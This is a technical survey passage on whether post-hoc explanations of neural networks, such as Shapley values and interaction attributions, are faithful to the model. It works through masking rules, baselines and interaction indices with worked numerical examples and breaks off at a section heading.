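# The reliability of post-hoc explanations of deep neural networks: interaction attributions and hierarchical explanations

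## What post-hoc explanations are, and what would make one faithful

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model produced a particular output. An analyst computes it after training, with a procedure separate from the model. For a deep neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights tuned during training, the explanation is usually a set of scores called attributions. Each attribution is a number that represents one input feature's share of the prediction. Features are the units of the input, such as the words of a film review, the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan application.

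A transparent model needs no separate explanation procedure, because a person can read its structure as the reason for its output. Examples include a short list of if-then rules and an additive model, which sums one term per feature. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Why do explanations fail?*, between rationales that come from the predictive model itself and those that come from another system on top of it. That other system can be wrong about the model, and users may then reject a good model or trust a bad one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat transparency as a claim that also needs checking. Their example is attention weights, which show how strongly a language model weights each word. Researchers once took these as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on that reading.

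The usual argument for explaining a model afterwards, rather than building a transparent one, is accuracy. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that on large datasets even experts often struggle to interpret the most accurate models. Advocates of transparent models dispute how often a model must be hard to interpret to be accurate. Post-hoc methods also leave the model unchanged, so they don't reduce its performance.

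People want these explanations for different purposes. A clinician may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may be looking for the spurious cue behind an error. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must send a notice with the "principal reasons" for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses all three cases to show why an explanation has to be accurate about the model. An explanation does harm if it merely reassures the clinician or sends the developer after the wrong cue.

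### Masks, value functions and the Shapley value

Many post-hoc methods remove part of the input and see how the output changes. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found this idea in 26 existing methods and traced it to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference", a nineteenth-century rule for finding causes by comparing cases that differ in one respect. They showed that three choices define any such method: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines (such as the predicted probability or the error), and how it summarises the results in a few scores.

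Most networks require a complete input, so the analyst can't directly run one on a review with words missing and has to extend the model. A mask is a choice of which features to keep and which to remove, and a value function $v$ gives an output for every mask. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $S$ is the group that the mask keeps, then $v(S)$ is the output with only $S$ present, $v(N)$ is the ordinary prediction and $v(\varnothing)$ is the output with everything removed. The values that replace removed features are called the baseline, which might be a blank word or an average over the data. In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) regard the value function as often the most consequential choice in this kind of explanation.

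With $n$ features there are $2^n$ masks, far too many outputs to show anybody. The most popular summary comes from game theory. Shapley (1953), in *A value for n-person games*, asked what a cooperative game is worth to each player. In the machine-learning version the features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. Start from the empty mask, add the features one at a time in some order, and note how far the output moves when feature $i$ arrives. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that movement over every possible order:

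$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\not\ni i} w(S)\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],\qquad w(S)=\frac{(n-1-|S|)!\;|S|!}{n!}$$

The sum runs over every group $S$ that does not contain $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in the group. The weight $w(S)$ is the fraction of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Four axioms single this formula out from all other ways of dividing the prediction:

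- Efficiency (also called completeness): the scores add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, the prediction minus the baseline output.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every group containing neither of them get the same score.
- Linearity: if a value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its two scores.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.

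Shapley's original list had three axioms because, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, his efficiency axiom already covered players who add nothing.

The uniqueness depends mostly on linearity. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe an alternative that gives zero to dummies and splits the prediction equally among all other features. It satisfies the other three axioms but is nearly useless. Linearity is also the axiom least obviously connected to what a person wants from an explanation, because few people asking about one model's prediction care how the scores would behave if someone added a second model to it.

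### Why one score per feature is not enough

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, give a small example in which nothing goes wrong with the calculation and the result still misleads. Take the model

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=x_1+2x_2x_3$$

at the input $(1,1,1)$, where the output is 3. Suppose that the three features are statistically independent and that each averages zero, and let removing a feature mean averaging over its possible values. Removing either $x_2$ or $x_3$ then wipes out the whole product. The feature $x_1$ adds 1 whenever it arrives. The feature $x_2$ adds 2 if $x_3$ is already there and nothing otherwise, which averages to 1, and the same goes for $x_3$. All three Shapley values are therefore 1.

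Yet the features don't matter equally at this input. Lower $x_1$ from 1 to 0 and the output drops from 3 to 2. Lower $x_2$ from 1 to 0 and it drops from 3 to 1. A reader who took the equal scores as a guide to what would happen if something changed would be off by a factor of two. Nor do the scores reproduce the value function that they summarise:

| Features kept | Output $v$ | Sum of their Shapley values |
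|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 1 | 2 |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 1 | 2 |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 2 | 2 |
| all three | 3 | 3 |

The values in half the rows do not match. No other set of three numbers would fix this, because any additive score that is correct for $x_2$ alone and for $x_3$ alone must be wrong for the two together.

The distortion can be much larger than a factor of two. Kumar and colleagues prove that if a model multiplies independent features that average zero, every feature gets the same Shapley value, whatever its own value is. If two features are 10 and 0.1, their product is 1 and each gets a score of 0.5. But adding one unit to the small feature raises the output by 10, while adding one to the large feature raises it by 0.1.

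What the scores leave out is an interaction, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. For two features $i$ and $j$, the discrete derivative measures it:

$$v(\{i,j\})-v(\{i\})-v(\{j\})+v(\varnothing)$$

This is the effect of adding $j$ when $i$ is present, minus the effect of adding $j$ when $i$ is absent. If the two features don't interact, the two effects are equal and the result is zero. In the example, $x_2$ and $x_3$ give $2-0-0+0=2$, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ give $1-1-0+0=0$. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) defines the same quantity with any group of other features already present, and its value can depend on that group. For the model $x_1x_2x_3$ at $(1,1,1)$, the discrete derivative of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0 with $x_3$ removed and 1 with $x_3$ kept. Summarizing a pair's interaction as one number therefore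 requires choosing how to combine the values from different contexts.

Words often interact. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of "not interesting" in a review that a network has to rate as positive or negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network's score is 0 with both words gone, −0.5 for "not" alone, +1 for "interesting" alone and −1 for the whole phrase. Occlusion, which deletes "interesting" from the phrase and moves the score from −1 to −0.5, gives the word a contribution of −0.5. Its Shapley value is +0.25, and on its own it is worth +1. Each value is correct for what it measures, but none of them shows that "not" has reversed "interesting". The reversal shows up in the discrete derivative, which is −1.5.

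Researchers have responded in two ways. The first, interaction attribution, scores groups of features as well as single ones, up to a chosen group size called the order. An order of 2 covers single features and pairs. In Sivill and Flach's example, a score of 1 for $x_1$, a score of 2 for the pair $x_2,x_3$ and zero for everything else would reproduce every row of the table. The rule that assigns the scores is called an interaction index, and there are several competing indices. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest using such scores to diagnose faults in a network. In their view, a sentiment network should show an interaction between "not" and the word it negates, and it needs fixing if it doesn't. The drawback is the number of possible groups, since a review of twenty words has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and more than a million groups in all.

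A hierarchical explanation shows only some of the possible groups of features. It is a tree that starts with single features, merges them into progressively larger groups and gives each node an importance score. *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018) introduced the idea with the phrase "not very good". The tree first joins "very" and "good" into a strongly positive phrase, then adds "not", which turns the score negative. The paper also used a tree to find the source of a mistake. A network had wrongly rated a film review as positive. It had correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer, critical phrase as negative, and the error appeared only at the node where the two phrases merged. If the tree is right about the network, a reader can immediately see where the error arose, which would not be possible from word scores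 alone.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it is right about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. An explanation can easily have one without the other, and the dangerous kind is plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached its result. If it doesn't, a more plausible explanation does the defendant more harm.

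An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model made its predictions. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't test faithfulness either. People who need an explanation don't know how the model works, so their ratings can only measure plausibility.

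*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested training methods that steer a model toward the evidence people consider relevant, in a setting with a deliberately planted shortcut. Some methods increased the plausibility of explanations more than their faithfulness, and one could make the model more robust to the shortcut while making its explanations less faithful.

Faithfulness also differs from truth about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a model can predict a phenomenon perfectly through a process that has nothing in common with the one that produces the phenomenon, and a faithful explanation will then describe the model's process. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg expect that counterexamples can be found for practically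 any method. They would rather know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

### Three things an explanation can be faithful to

"Faithful to the model" is still ambiguous, since an explanation might be right about at least three things: the model's outputs on masked inputs, its behaviour near the input, and its internal computation. An explanation that is right about one of these may be wrong about the others.

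Faithfulness to the outputs on masked inputs means that the scores predict what the model returns when features are missing. In the table above, the Shapley values failed this test on four of the eight rows. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds the condition that the model should have met such masked inputs during training. Otherwise the scores may perfectly match the model's outputs on off-distribution inputs, which are artificial inputs of a kind it never learned to handle, and those outputs may have little to do with the prediction being explained. There is also more than one way to test faithfulness on masked inputs. Suppose a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", and either word is enough for a negative rating. An explanation that lists only "dreadful" does well on a test that keeps only that word, but badly on a test that deletes only that word. Shanklin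 and colleagues prove that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

A refused loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs an explanation that is faithful to the model's behaviour near the input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness in this sense, saying that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. Kumar and colleagues give an example in which a score fits the masked outputs but can mislead about nearby inputs. Let $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so that the average output is 0. At $x=1$ the output is 2 and the Shapley value of $x$ is 2. With a single feature there are only two masks, and the score fits both exactly. Any change to $x$ would lower the output, since 2 is the maximum, but an applicant might well conclude from the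 large positive score that increasing $x$ would raise it.

Interaction scores don't remove this gap. Replacing $x_2$ with its cube in Sivill and Flach's model gives $x_1+2x_2^3x_3$. If $x_2$ is distributed symmetrically around zero, both models have the same eight masked outputs at $(1,1,1)$, so any explanation that depends only on those outputs is the same for both, whatever its interaction order. But raising $x_2$ to 1.1 changes the original model's output to 3.2 and the altered model's to about 3.66.

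An explanation can match a network's output on every input and still be unfaithful to its internal computation. For example, a network could compute $2x_2x_3$ by multiplying, or by squaring the sum of $x_2$ and $x_3$, subtracting the square of their difference and halving the result. Both methods always give the same output, but through different steps. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses "explanatory faithfulness" only for a match with the steps, and calls a match with the outputs "behavioural faithfulness".

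The difference matters most for inputs unlike the training data, where two mechanisms that agreed on the training data may give different outputs. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, gives a small example of this difference. The original model computes absolute values, and a second network learns to imitate it using as few active units as possible. When one data point made up about 5% of the training examples, the second network developed a unit, absent from the original model, that memorised that point.

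Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness nonetheless assume that two models which make the same predictions must reason in the same way. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) constructs a counterexample in which a network with feedback loops and a simple one-way chain have identical output distributions at the moment of response. No number of trials that set the input and read the output can tell them apart, and masking the input only adds more trials of that kind. Recording a single unit inside the network can distinguish them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, although some partial recordings cannot distinguish them at all.

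## Deciding what counts as removing a feature

An analyst who removes income from a loan application has to put some other value in its place, and different replacements give different outputs. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) lists fifteen explanation methods built on the Shapley value, which together use nine rules for removing a feature. One rule requires training a new model for every group of features. Most of the others keep the model and replace the removed values.

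### Three ways to fill the gap

Let $x$ be the input, $x_S$ the values of the kept features and $\bar S$ the set of removed ones. The simplest choice is a fixed baseline $b$, which supplies the same replacement values for every mask:

$$v_{\text{fixed}}(S)=f(x_S,\,b_{\bar S})$$

Black pixels are a common baseline for images, but any feature that already equals its baseline value scores zero, because removing it changes nothing. With a black baseline, the black pupil of an eye scores zero even if the network relies on it.

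The interventional value function uses the whole dataset in place of one baseline. The analyst draws a random input $X$ from the data, copies its values into the removed positions and averages the output over many draws:

$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The draw ignores the values of the kept features. The conditional value function respects them, averaging only over inputs that agree with what the mask keeps:

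$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Suppose a loan applicant is 22 and the analyst removes the feature for years worked. Some interventional draws will give the applicant a thirty-year career, while conditional draws come only from the work histories of other 22-year-olds. If the features are statistically independent, the kept features carry no information about the removed ones, and the two functions are the same.

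### A worked example

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. Two binary features are always equal, with $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ equally likely. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, which does not depend on $x_2$. The input to explain is $(1,1)$.

Both value functions return 1/2 when both features are removed, and 1 when $x_1$ is kept, with or without $x_2$. They differ when only $x_2$ is kept. The interventional function samples $x_1$ independently of $x_2$, so 0 and 1 are equally likely and it returns 1/2. The conditional function returns 1 because $x_2=1$ guarantees $x_1=1$.

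With the interventional outputs, $x_1$ adds 1/2 and $x_2$ adds nothing in either order, so their scores are 1/2 and 0. The discrete derivative is $1-1-\tfrac12+\tfrac12=0$. With the conditional outputs, whichever feature comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 1/4. The discrete derivative is $1-1-1+\tfrac12=-\tfrac12$.

Conditional removal therefore gives half the credit to a feature that the model never reads, and produces an interaction in a model that uses only one variable. The interaction of −1/2 reflects a fact about the data, that the two features carry the same information. Someone who took it for a fact about the model would look for a mechanism that doesn't exist. The conditional scores would be exactly the same if the model read $x_2$ and ignored $x_1$.

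Now change the model to

$$g(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10\,x_1(1-x_2)$$

The extra term is zero at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, so $g$ agrees with $f$ on every input that occurs. But $g$ returns 11 at the impossible input $(1,0)$. When the interventional function keeps $x_1=1$ and draws $x_2$, it evaluates $g$ at that input half the time, so its output for that mask becomes $(11+1)/2=6$.

| | $f$, interventional | $g$, interventional | $f$ or $g$, conditional |
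|---|---|---|---|
| Output, nothing kept | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Output, $x_1$ kept | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Output, $x_2$ kept | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Output, both kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score of $x_1$ | 1/2 | 3 | 1/4 |
| Score of $x_2$ | 0 | −2.5 | 1/4 |
| Interaction | 0 | −5 | −1/2 |

A single input that never occurs has changed the scores from 1/2 and 0 to 3 and −2.5, and has created an interaction five times the size of the prediction. These numbers assume that when both features are removed, the analyst draws the pair together from the data. Kumar and colleagues note that Quantitative Input Influence draws each removed feature separately. The draws for the empty mask then include $(1,0)$, which makes its value 3. The scores become 1.75 and −3.75, with an interaction of −2.5.

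Whether −5 is a mistake depends on what someone wants to know. Multiplied out, $g$ is $11x_1-10x_1x_2$, so its formula contains an interaction, and an engineer who might feed it $(1,0)$ would want to know that. A person asking why the model returned 1 at $(1,1)$ probably wouldn't. With a deep network there is a further reason to doubt the −5, because training never constrained the output at $(1,0)$ and the value of 11 there may be an accident.

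### A catch-22 and three replies

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two value functions a "catch-22". The conditional function requires a separate distribution of the missing features for each of the $2^n$ masks. These distributions are unknown, so the analyst must model the data as well as explain the model. The scores also depend on which features the analyst lists. To illustrate their argument with numbers, suppose a model multiplies two independent coin flips $x_A$ and $x_B$, coded 0 and 1, and both come up 1. Each feature scores 3/8. If the analyst lists an exact copy of $x_B$ as a third feature, the score of $x_A$ rises to 5/12, while $x_B$ and its copy get 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. The model behaves as before, but $x_A$ now looks more important than $x_B$. If $x_B$ were a protected attribute and the copy an innocuous-looking proxy, a fairness audit that listed the proxy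 would report different figures from one that left it out.

The interventional function avoids these problems but runs the model on off-distribution inputs. Kumar and colleagues imagine a dataset whose third feature is always the product of the first two. Replacing the third feature with its value from another row almost always breaks that relationship, producing an input unlike any in the training data. The model's output there depends on how it happens to extrapolate, and a developer can exploit that to make a discriminatory model look fair.

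Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional function is the right one in principle. They separate the real features of a person from the numbers that someone types into the algorithm. Income and age may influence each other in the world in ways nobody knows, but the typed numbers cause the output, and this is the only causal knowledge the argument needs. Asking what a typed number contributes means setting it and leaving the other inputs to vary as they normally do. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks a value that someone sets rather than observes, this gives

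$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

which is the interventional value function.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP, their widely used Shapley method, with the conditional function, but computed it as if the features were independent, which amounts to using the interventional function. Janzing and colleagues objected to other researchers' attempts to improve this approximation, because they thought the interventional function was the right one. They also explain how a conditional score can credit an unused feature when Shapley's dummy axiom seems to forbid it. The axiom concerns the value function, and in their example $x_2$ changes the conditional value function even though it never changes $f$. These arguments settle what the effect of an input means, but they don't make a network's response to an impossible input any more informative.

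*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues the opposite. If the data obey a constraint, anyone can add a term that is zero whenever the constraint holds without changing any prediction on real data. The term $10x_1(1-x_2)$ is an example. The original and modified models can have different interventional scores but must have the same conditional scores.

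Frye and colleagues compared interventional and conditional importance on census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then fine-tuned a copy with a penalty for changing its output when the sex field was switched. The two networks were equally accurate and agreed on more than 98.5% of the data. The interventional importance of sex fell to zero in the second network, but its conditional importance was similar in both. Frye and colleagues count the zero as a failure, because the networks behave alike and so share a bias. But the zero also correctly shows that the second network's output no longer depended on the sex field. A developer checking for that dependence needs the interventional score, while a regulator worried about proxies for sex needs the conditional one.

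Their experiment on outliers is harder to dismiss. They generated rows of twenty features that were all close to 0 or all close to 1, except that in 1% of rows the first five features took the opposite value from the rest. A detector learned to find these outliers with perfect accuracy, so a correct explanation should give those five features the five largest scores. The interventional explanation failed to do this for a quarter of outliers when the data had almost no noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level tested. The conditional explanation was wrong far less often. The interventional calculation was creating outliers of its own, because splicing two ordinary rows together often produces some values near 0 and others near 1.

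Frye and colleagues also offer two ways of estimating the conditional function. A generative network can learn to fill in missing features plausibly, given the kept ones, and the original model then runs on the completed inputs. Alternatively, a surrogate network can learn to predict the original model's output from the masked input. Under squared error, its best possible prediction is the conditional expectation. For a network that recognised handwritten digits, the squared error was 0.0448 with interventional splicing, 0.0257 with the generative network and 0.0121 with the surrogate, which also needed about a tenth as many runs of the model as the generative method. These figures show that the estimation works, but not that the conditional function is the right target, because the conditional expectation minimises this error by definition. The surrogate is also another trained model, so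 its mistakes carry over into the explanation.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that what Kumar and colleagues see as a flaw reflects two legitimate questions. In their first experiment, a bank's model predicts loan defaults, and each applicant replaces up to ten features with the average value, starting with those that the explanation ranks highest. Following the interventional scores reduced the predicted risk much more than following the conditional scores. In the second, they simulated patients' response to a drug from 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. The conditional scores recovered more of the true genes because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. So a loan applicant should get interventional scores, which are true to the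 model, and a biologist should get conditional scores, which are true to the data.

The distinction is useful, but the loan result was close to guaranteed. In a linear model, the interventional score of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, its coefficient times its distance from the average, which is also how far the prediction moves when the applicant sets the feature to the average. Linear models also have no interactions and extrapolate predictably, so the experiments don't test the problem that $g$ illustrates. For a deep network, being true to the model has greater drawbacks than they suggest. The biologists could also have used a different linear model, one that itself spreads weight over correlated genes. It did about as well with interventional scores and took seconds to fit, while the conditional scores needed six hours of preparation.

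For interaction scores, both functions cause problems, whatever the purpose. The conditional function mixes redundancy in the data with interaction in the model, and the interventional function mixes learned interactions with artifacts of extrapolation. Chen and colleagues suggest re-expressing a model in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the two functions agree. This would remove both problems, but they leave it to future work.

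### Looking for a good baseline

Researchers who work with images and text mostly use replacement values, and some have tried to test them. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, show how a baseline can complicate an explanation. Their example is the function

$$f(x_p,x_q)=w\,(x_p-2)(x_q-3)$$

at $x_p=3$, $x_q=4$, where the output is $w$. Choose 2 and 3 as the baselines, and removing either feature sets the product to zero. The explanation consists of one interaction of size $w$, and each feature scores $w/2$. Choose 1 and 1, and the outputs are $2w$ with nothing kept, $-2w$ with only $x_p$, $-w$ with only $x_q$ and $w$ with both. The same prediction now breaks down into a constant of $2w$, separate effects of $-4w$ and $-3w$, and an interaction of $6w$. The Shapley values become $-w$ and 0. For a product of many such factors,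 $m$ wrong baselines can turn one interaction into as many as $2^m$ separate terms.

Ren and colleagues therefore prefer the baseline that gives the simplest explanation, and they developed a way to learn it. They then used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) to measure how much of a network's interaction structure survived masking or appeared because of it, where lower values are better.

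| Replacement for removed pixels | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average over the data | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurred image | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional draws | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The average was the best simple choice on digits and the worst choice on photographs, so no standard filler is safe to carry over from one dataset to another. The learned baselines clearly scored best, but the measure favors the properties they were designed to have. It is sensible to prefer simplicity, but simplicity doesn't prove that a network treats a value as absent. The example expands to $w(x_px_q-3x_p-2x_q+6)$, and nothing in that form marks 2 and 3 as special. Planting known interactions in a model is a more independent test of a baseline.

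Another approach keeps the filler and corrects the network's outputs. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give the example of a network that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction flipped to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure this "missingness bias" by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs. The usual remedies are more realistic fillers, retraining on masked inputs, or an architecture that accepts missing values. Their method takes much less computation. It freezes the network and fits a linear correction to its outputs, so that the corrected output on a masked input matches the class the network predicted for the complete input.

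On medical images, text and tables, the correction often beat more demanding remedies, although retraining did best on the brain scans. Built-in support for missing values made the bias worse on two of the three tabular datasets. The measure counts every shift between classes as bias, even though "healthy" is a reasonable answer when random masking sometimes hides the tumour. This can't explain all of the skew, which persisted when Sridhar and colleagues avoided masking the central region. The resulting scores explain the corrected model, which is fine if that model is the one in use, as Sridhar and colleagues intend, but they are less informative about the original.

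### Removing words from a language model

In text, unlike in images, an analyst can delete a feature such as a word outright. But language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and deleting one token can change the meaning of what remains. *TabSHAP* (2026) gives the example of a prompt containing "Age: 50", which describes a newborn if the 5 is deleted. It avoids this problem by deleting whole fields, name and value together.

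Replacing characters can also change how a model splits its input into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) examined a DNA language model that groups letters into tokens. A sequence of 512 letters took about 112 tokens on average, but masking 300 of the letters raised this to about 446 because the masks broke up the groups. The change in output then reflects the new segmentation as well as the missing evidence. Masking a word after the model has processed the sentence avoids this problem but leaves traces of the word in the representations of its neighbours. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) compared this late masking with actually deleting the same words. The two methods agreed moderately on sentiment strength and only weakly on class probabilities.

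Recent papers disagree on whether replacing removed words with a special mask token avoids off-distribution artefacts. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) uses such a token and maintains that it introduces none. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* accepts one only for a model that learned by filling in masked text, because training has taught that model to treat the token as missing information. Most chatbots learn by predicting the next token, so they have no token trained to represent absence, and zeros and padding are just unfamiliar input to them. The second position is more convincing, since a token's name doesn't determine how a network responds to it. Evidence from *ICE* (2026) is consistent with this. On GPT-2, an older next-token model, attention-based explanations had a win rate of 59.8% in its faithfulness test when words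 were deleted, but about 13% when they were replaced with "unknown" or padding tokens, a drop *ICE* attributes to degenerate outputs.

Attention masking is a promising alternative that leaves the token in place but stops the rest of the model from reading it. In *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared it with five replacements in a model that answers questions about pictures. They removed the whole picture and measured how far the model's answers diverged from its answers to the question alone, with zero meaning no difference. The divergence was 0.37 for attention masking, about 1.4 for substitute tokens, and between 2.7 and 3.3 for black, grey or blurred pictures, which still give the model an image to process.

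The same experiment shows which conclusions hold even with a poor removal method. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues used their attributions to score how far each answer relied on language habits instead of the image. All six removal methods ranked the 100 test questions in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of about 0.95 or higher against attention masking, but the sign of the scores was less stable. For questions the model got wrong, the average score was +0.18 with attention masking and −0.15 with an average token. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) likewise repeated its evaluation with padding in place of zeros, and the ranking of methods stayed the same on two of its three model families. It avoided the tokens that mark the beginning or end of a text, because models can attend heavily to these whatever the context.

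Both checks concern rankings of whole examples or methods, so they don't show whether an individual interaction score is stable under a different removal rule. In the hand-worked example, changing the value function moved the interaction from 0 to −1/2 for the same model. An analyst who wants to rely on an individual score should recompute it under a second removal rule. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to state the value function with the scores, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing explanations only under identical perturbations.

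Chatbots usually choose their words at random from a probability distribution, so the same mask can give two different outputs. *llmSHAP* (2025) warns that some of the Shapley axioms can fail as a result. Storing and reusing one output per mask makes the value function consistent, but the stored values still contain noise. This noise affects interactions more than single features, because a discrete derivative combines four outputs, while a single feature's contribution to one group combines two. If the noise is independent, the derivative's variance is twice as large. If a model exposes its probabilities, an analyst can avoid the sampling noise by using them directly.

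## Choosing an interaction index

After choosing a removal rule, an analyst needs an interaction index to turn the masked outputs into scores. Different indices can assign different sizes, and even different signs, to the same interaction.

Suppose a fraud detector returns 1 if a payment is large, foreign and made at night, and 0 otherwise. An analyst wants an order-two explanation of a payment with all three features, which requires six scores, one for each feature and one for each pair. But the detector consists of a single three-way term, with no individual or pairwise effects. An index can therefore only leave the term out or spread it over the individual features and pairs.

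### Möbius coefficients

The Möbius coefficient of a group is the part of the value function that belongs to exactly that group:

$$a(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

The coefficient of a pair is its discrete derivative with all other features removed. For three features, the coefficient is their joint output minus the coefficients of all smaller groups within the three. In the fraud detector, the group of three has a coefficient of 1 and all other groups have 0. The coefficients of all the groups inside $S$ add up to $v(S)$, so the full list reproduces every masked output.

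Most other indices also look at what a group does when other features are present. The discrete derivative of a group $S$ in a context $C$, the set of other features present, is

$$\Delta_S v(C)=\sum_{R\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S\setminus R|}\,v(R\cup C)$$

*Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* (Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal) studies the indices that average this quantity over contexts, with weights that depend only on the numbers of features involved. The Möbius coefficient, which puts all its weight on the empty context, is the only index in this family for which a group's score never depends on features outside the group.

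The full list has $2^n$ entries, and cutting it short can leave out everything that matters. If the list stops at order two, the fraud detector gets six zeros for an output of 1. The coefficients can also be much larger than the output. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a task for 11 people that nobody can do alone. A team of two or more produces one unit per person, minus a penalty, here 0.1, for every pair, because any two people may fail to cooperate. The whole team therefore produces 5.5. The Möbius coefficient is 0 for each person and 1.9 for each pair, but −3 for each group of three, +4 for each group of four, and so on to −11 for the whole team. The 462 groups of six alone contribute 2,772, and groups of other sizes cancel nearly all of it. The terms above order two all arise because a person alone produces 0 instead of 1.

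### Why four axioms no longer give one answer

For single features, the proof that the Shapley value is unique takes only a few lines. Let $u_T$ be the value function that returns 1 when every feature in $T$ is present and 0 otherwise, like the fraud detector. The dummy axiom gives zero to features outside $T$. Symmetry and efficiency then give $1/|T|$ to each feature inside it. Apart from a constant, any value function is a sum of such functions, each multiplied by its Möbius coefficient, so linearity settles every other case:

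$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{a(T)}{|T|}$$

The Shapley value divides each Möbius coefficient equally among the features in its group. Sarpong and Commey point out that later uniqueness results reuse this argument.

The four axioms don't determine unique scores for groups. In the fraud detector, symmetry requires the three features to have the same score $s$ and the three pairs to have the same score $p$. Efficiency, extended to groups, requires all the scores to add up to the output, so $3s+3p=1$. The dummy axiom doesn't help because every feature matters, and linearity only relates one value function to another. Scores of $s=1/3$ and $p=0$ satisfy all four axioms, as do $s=0$ and $p=1/3$, and even $s=100$ and $p=-99\tfrac{2}{3}$. Researchers have to add another requirement to get a unique answer, and they have chosen different ones.

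### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

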